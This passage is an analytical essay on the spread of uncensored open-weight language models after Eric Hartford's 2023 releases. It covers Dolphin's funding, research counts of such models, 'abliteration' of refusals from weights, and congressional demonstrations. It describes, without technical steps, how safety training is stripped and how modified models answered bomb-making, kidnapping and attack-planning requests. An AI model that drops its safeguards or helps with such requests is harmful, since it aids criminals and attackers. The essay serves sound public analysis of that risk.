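The dispute started before Hartford had published these arguments. A Hugging Face activity page lists a thread on WizardLM-7B-Uncensored titled "Report : Legal issue(s)". It was the fourth discussion on the model's page, and the sixth was Delcos's thank-you message of 8 May, so the report was probably posted by then, a week before the blog post. The title doesn't specify the legal issue. It may have been the licence, which at the time wrongly allowed commercial use, but this is a guess.

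A much more serious allegation appeared on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models at home. In a post title preserved in LLM Finetuning's */r/LocalLLaMA Yearly*, the poster accused a Hugging Face user of threatening and harassing Hartford, and of trying to have the model removed and get him fired from Microsoft. The poster also asked readers to support Hartford. The title gives one side's account and includes no evidence. The model stayed online. 404 Media later called Hartford a former Microsoft engineer but did not connect his departure with the dispute.

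Other apparent complaints were jokes. In *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a Hugging Face user threatened to call the "internet police" about "thought crimes" unless the model came down by the next day. Most people who replied played along, and one claimed the model had scratched their car and stolen their apples. A few replies were serious, including one that said people should be free to choose their own values. Another complained that the supposedly uncensored model still refused some test questions and seemed to need reassurance before answering.

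*I am like so super outraged* is a longer parody in which WizardLM-13B-Uncensored gives a family night terrors and prompts a baby's first words. Its writer also made the point that language models existed to babysit humanity according to the values of "twelve or so data scientists". The writer expected Vice or The Verge to publish an outraged article and asked to be in the screenshot. These threads show how Hartford's supporters imagined their opponents, but not how many real opponents he had.

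Opinion outside the forums was more divided than in the parodies. 404 Media was critical, and compared uncensored models to downloadable blueprints for 3D-printed guns, which society also hasn't worked out how to handle. But the same article quoted Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla Foundation researcher who studies racism and sexism in training data, defending openness. Birhane said that open datasets can be bad too, but outsiders can at least see what is in them, and suspected that OpenAI's were worse. Free-speech advocates have made a related case about access to ideas. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a Vanderbilt University researcher, argued in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) that as more people get their information from chatbots, heavy restrictions reduce the range of perspectives they can find. A person could accept both of these arguments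 for open or less restrictive AI and still want a model to refuse to help with a bomb.

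## What became of uncensored models after 2023

By early 2026, at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts had published uncensored models of their own, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs. Other people had removed refusals before Hartford, and most of those who do it now use a method he did not invent.

### How much of the trend goes back to Hartford

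Other developers could reuse Hartford's datasets, his models and his idea. Reuse of the datasets is the easiest to trace, because developers often name their training data. George Sung, for example, used Hartford's Wizard-Vicuna conversations to fine-tune OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of LLaMA without Meta's ban on commercial use. Nobody seems to have counted how many others reused the data.

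Copies of the models spread more widely but are weaker evidence of Hartford's influence. Repackagers such as TheBloke compressed ordinary models as well as uncensored ones, so a copy mainly shows that somebody expected demand. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) suggests that the demand lasted, as TheBloke still ranked in the top twenty accounts hosting uncensored models by downloads, despite having become much less active.

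Imitation is the hardest to establish, since someone else had filtered the Vicuna data before Hartford began. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, names WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a prominent example of a model made from uncensored data. It also describes Nous-Capybara, whose makers deliberately removed the alignment content from three datasets, then used them to tune a model from the French company Mistral. Hartford had used the same approach, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they got it from him.

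Safety researchers also found that refusals were easy to remove. Sokhansanj cites one team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that made Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had previously rejected. These researchers wanted to know how well the safeguards held up, and would presumably have done the work even if Hartford had published nothing.

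Releases of uncensored models first picked up around the middle of 2023. This fits both Hartford's post that May and Meta's release of Llama 2 in July, so the timing doesn't show whether his post caused the increase. Sokhansanj found that later jumps also tended to follow new base models. The largest growth came in the second half of 2024, after researchers had published the method that most people now use, so it is difficult to give Hartford much credit for that growth. He was an early popularizer who supplied a recipe, several working models and an argument for making more. Without him, uncensored models would probably have spread anyway, perhaps a little later.

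### Dolphin, from a grant to a commercial product

Hartford's most lasting influence came through Dolphin, which he began as an open implementation of Microsoft's Orca model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sponsored it. On 30 August 2023, the firm announced a grant program for open-source AI developers. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the useful work that small teams were doing, along with instruction tuning and security research. Bornstein and Radovanovic stressed that the grants gave the firm no stake in the projects.

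Hartford told 404 Media that a16z had paid for the computing power needed to finish Dolphin and had no control over the project. The firm's only condition was that it could decide whether he thanked it when he released the model. It also planned a dinner where the recipients could meet, hoping this would lead to some startup ideas. It did not disclose how much it was giving.

The first round had eight recipients, according to *Import AI 339*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023). Besides "fine-tuning uncensored LLMs", the funded projects included compressing models to run locally and building a web interface for them. The firm was therefore also funding tools for running a model like Dolphin at home. Clark saw the grants as a move in a culture war between people who want to make AI safe through central control and people who would rather spread it widely. He expected the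 grants to help a16z present itself as siding with the "little guy".

Dolphin spread widely. On GitHub, the main site for sharing software, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. Dolphin models powered 499 of them, or 30%. The main reason was that Dolphin was easy to install. It is in the registry of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, so users can install it with a single command. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

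The 30% is a share of projects, not users. Models from another producer, huihui-ai, powered only 109 applications, but those applications had collected 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") given to the whole group. Dolphin's share shows that developers chose Hartford's own later models, but not that he inspired other people to make theirs.

Venice.ai later commissioned a version of Dolphin for its paid service, which sells access to 144 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Venice's own figures, the commissioned model refused 2.2% of requests. Hobbyists then repackaged it 73 times on Hugging Face, and 77 projects on GitHub used either the model or Venice's service. At least one of those projects was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to cybercriminals.

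Venice fits Hartford's principle that whoever provides a service should choose its alignment. It chose to have very little and made that a selling point. A Palo Alto startup did something similar on 31 August 2026, when it launched a version of a Chinese open model that *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) described as "minus many of the usual safeguards". Such services were still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to AI models.

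### Three counts of uncensored models

Three research groups have tried to measure how many uncensored models there are, and their totals look hard to reconcile: 3,471, 8,608 and 11,598.

The lowest count comes from 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face for several dozen telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified the 17,727 candidates this produced and rejected 30% as false matches. Among the rest were 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. All were published between January 2024 and early March 2026, so the count excludes Hartford's 2023 releases. No person checked the classifications, so the error rate is unknown.

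Sokhansanj also searched by keyword, up to 9 September 2025, and found 8,608 repositories. This total includes both originals and copies, so the comparable 10a Labs figure is 12,182, which covers originals, copies and merged models. The 10a Labs count ran for another six months, during which production rose sharply, so the two studies probably agree better than they appear to from their headline numbers. However, Sokhansanj's keywords were rather broad and included "roleplay", a label many people put on a model without having removed anything from it.

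Lin and colleagues mapped 17,104 models by how each was made, including the model it derived from and the data its makers used, rather than relying on names. Starting from 1,218 models and 89 datasets already known to be uncensored, they trained a program to infer which other models were too, and arrived at 11,598. They then checked a random sample of 84 and judged all of them to be uncensored, so the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 4%.

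That accuracy depends on their definition of "uncensored", which covers any model without proper safeguards that can produce harmful content. The most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model whose makers had never added any safeguards to remove. By the same standard, Meta's original LLaMA would count as uncensored, although it refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 test on LessWrong. The count of 11,598 is a reasonable estimate of how many models a criminal could use, but it greatly overstates how many people followed Hartford's example.

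Two of the studies also tested whether models labelled uncensored really were. Lin and colleagues reported a response success rate of 92.73% for one model trained on harmful content. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulation, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

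The gap is too large to be an accident, but some of it may reflect which models people chose to modify rather than the effect of the modification. The 20 modified models came from different families, and the five unmodified models can't have been the originals of them all. The modified models also failed to comply a fifth of the time, counting garbled answers as well as refusals. The 80.0% figure comes from the original article, to which Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page correction in January.

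### What the counts leave out

None of these totals measures harm. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the uncensored models, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One person can download the same model many times, and Hugging Face does not publish figures per user. Downloads also do not show what people do with a model afterwards.

The applications on GitHub are better evidence of actual use. 10a Labs classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total were tools for processing documents. Its broad definition of "malicious" covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might well include some erotica. Only nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated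 malware generators. The applications averaged about seven stars on GitHub, so some may have had no users apart from their authors.

Lin and colleagues found more direct signs of misuse. They identified 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, some with instructions for building cheap substitutes for commercial crime chatbots. They also found 52 web applications running on such models, for purposes ranging from erotic roleplay, some of it involving children, to writing malicious code. This is evidence that criminals want these models, but it doesn't show how many crimes would have failed without them.

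The other evidence is anecdotal. NPR reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored AI. It also noted that people had used popular chatbots, with their guardrails in place, to plan mass violence. To show that uncensored models make things worse, one would need cases where someone got something from them that they could not have gotten from a search engine or from ChatGPT with a simple trick. None of the three studies looked for such cases.

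### Removing refusals from finished models

Most uncensored models are now made by editing a finished model's weights instead of filtering its training data. Models edited this way are called "abliterated". In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024, and that they outnumbered models uncensored by all other methods. Automation accounts for much of the recent increase. By 10a Labs' count, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before a tool released in late 2025 made the process easy, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Hartford has also used this kind of editing, combining it with further training in the Dolphin model he made for Venice.

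Anyone can now remove the refusals from a finished model, which undercuts Hartford's claim that custom alignment has to start from an unaligned assistant. In 2023 he could build one only because WizardLM's makers had published their training data, which few companies do. Now developers don't need to supply an unaligned version, and nobody has to repeat the instruction tuning.

An edited model is also further from the assistant without values that Hartford said he wanted. Removing the refusals leaves most of the developer's other tuning in place, including the model's tone and, presumably, its opinions. A Republican who removes the refusals from a model with progressive leanings would therefore still have a model with those leanings. The cheerful manner that disturbed the terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter is probably left over from the original assistant.

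Hartford's argument about ownership is now stronger in practice, whatever its merits in principle, because the owner of a computer can overrule the company that trained the model with a cheap laptop and little expertise. But this also weakens the case for publishing uncensored models, because people with a good reason to want one can make it themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that determined criminals could do the same, but he considered that different from giving such models to everyone.

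### Congress and Hugging Face in 2026

In April 2026, researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism center funded by the Department of Homeland Security, let House members try models without guardrails at a closed-door briefing. One member told Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got a reply in under three seconds. The demonstration showed that the models would answer such questions, but not whether the answers would have worked, which few members of Congress have the expertise to judge.

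A week later Garbarino and the chairman of the House's China committee opened an investigation into Chinese AI models, including open-weight ones. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), mentioned cybersecurity and the copying of American models, so missing refusals were not the main complaint. But the two subjects overlap. In the 10a Labs data, the Chinese share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen models, and has stayed near half since.

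NCITE returned on 1 September with a demonstration for all of Congress. One staff member asked a chatbot whether to carry out the attack it had just planned, and it replied, "Yes, you should." In its account of the day, NCITE (2026) wrote that no abliterated model existed in 2023 and that there are now more than 5,000. This is true of abliteration but could mislead people about the history of uncensored models, since Hartford's were already available in May 2023.

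The most practical decisions, about which models to host, fall to Hugging Face. Its content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for either. In early October 2026 it removed one that its maker had labelled for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that others with similar labels were still available in November, including some by the same person, and Hugging Face did not respond when asked why. The potential harm is greater than it was in 2023. The removed model was a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that Anthropic had found could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

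Stricter enforcement might achieve less than it seems. Deleting an original model leaves its copies in place, and each original has 2.4 copies on average. The copies are a better target, since three accounts made 52% of those that 10a Labs counted. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, further copies of its models remain elsewhere. A new owner may also soon decide any new policy. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that developers "will choose the models they want" (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*).

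The Senate has since turned its attention to ordinary chatbots. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported that the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee was preparing hearings because government investigators had obtained proposals for a terrorist attack from all four of the most-used AI platforms. At the April briefing, NCITE had shown an ordinary model refusing such a request, in contrast to what an abliterated model would do. If the four most popular services can also comply, a law aimed only at uncensored models would miss the chatbots that most people use.
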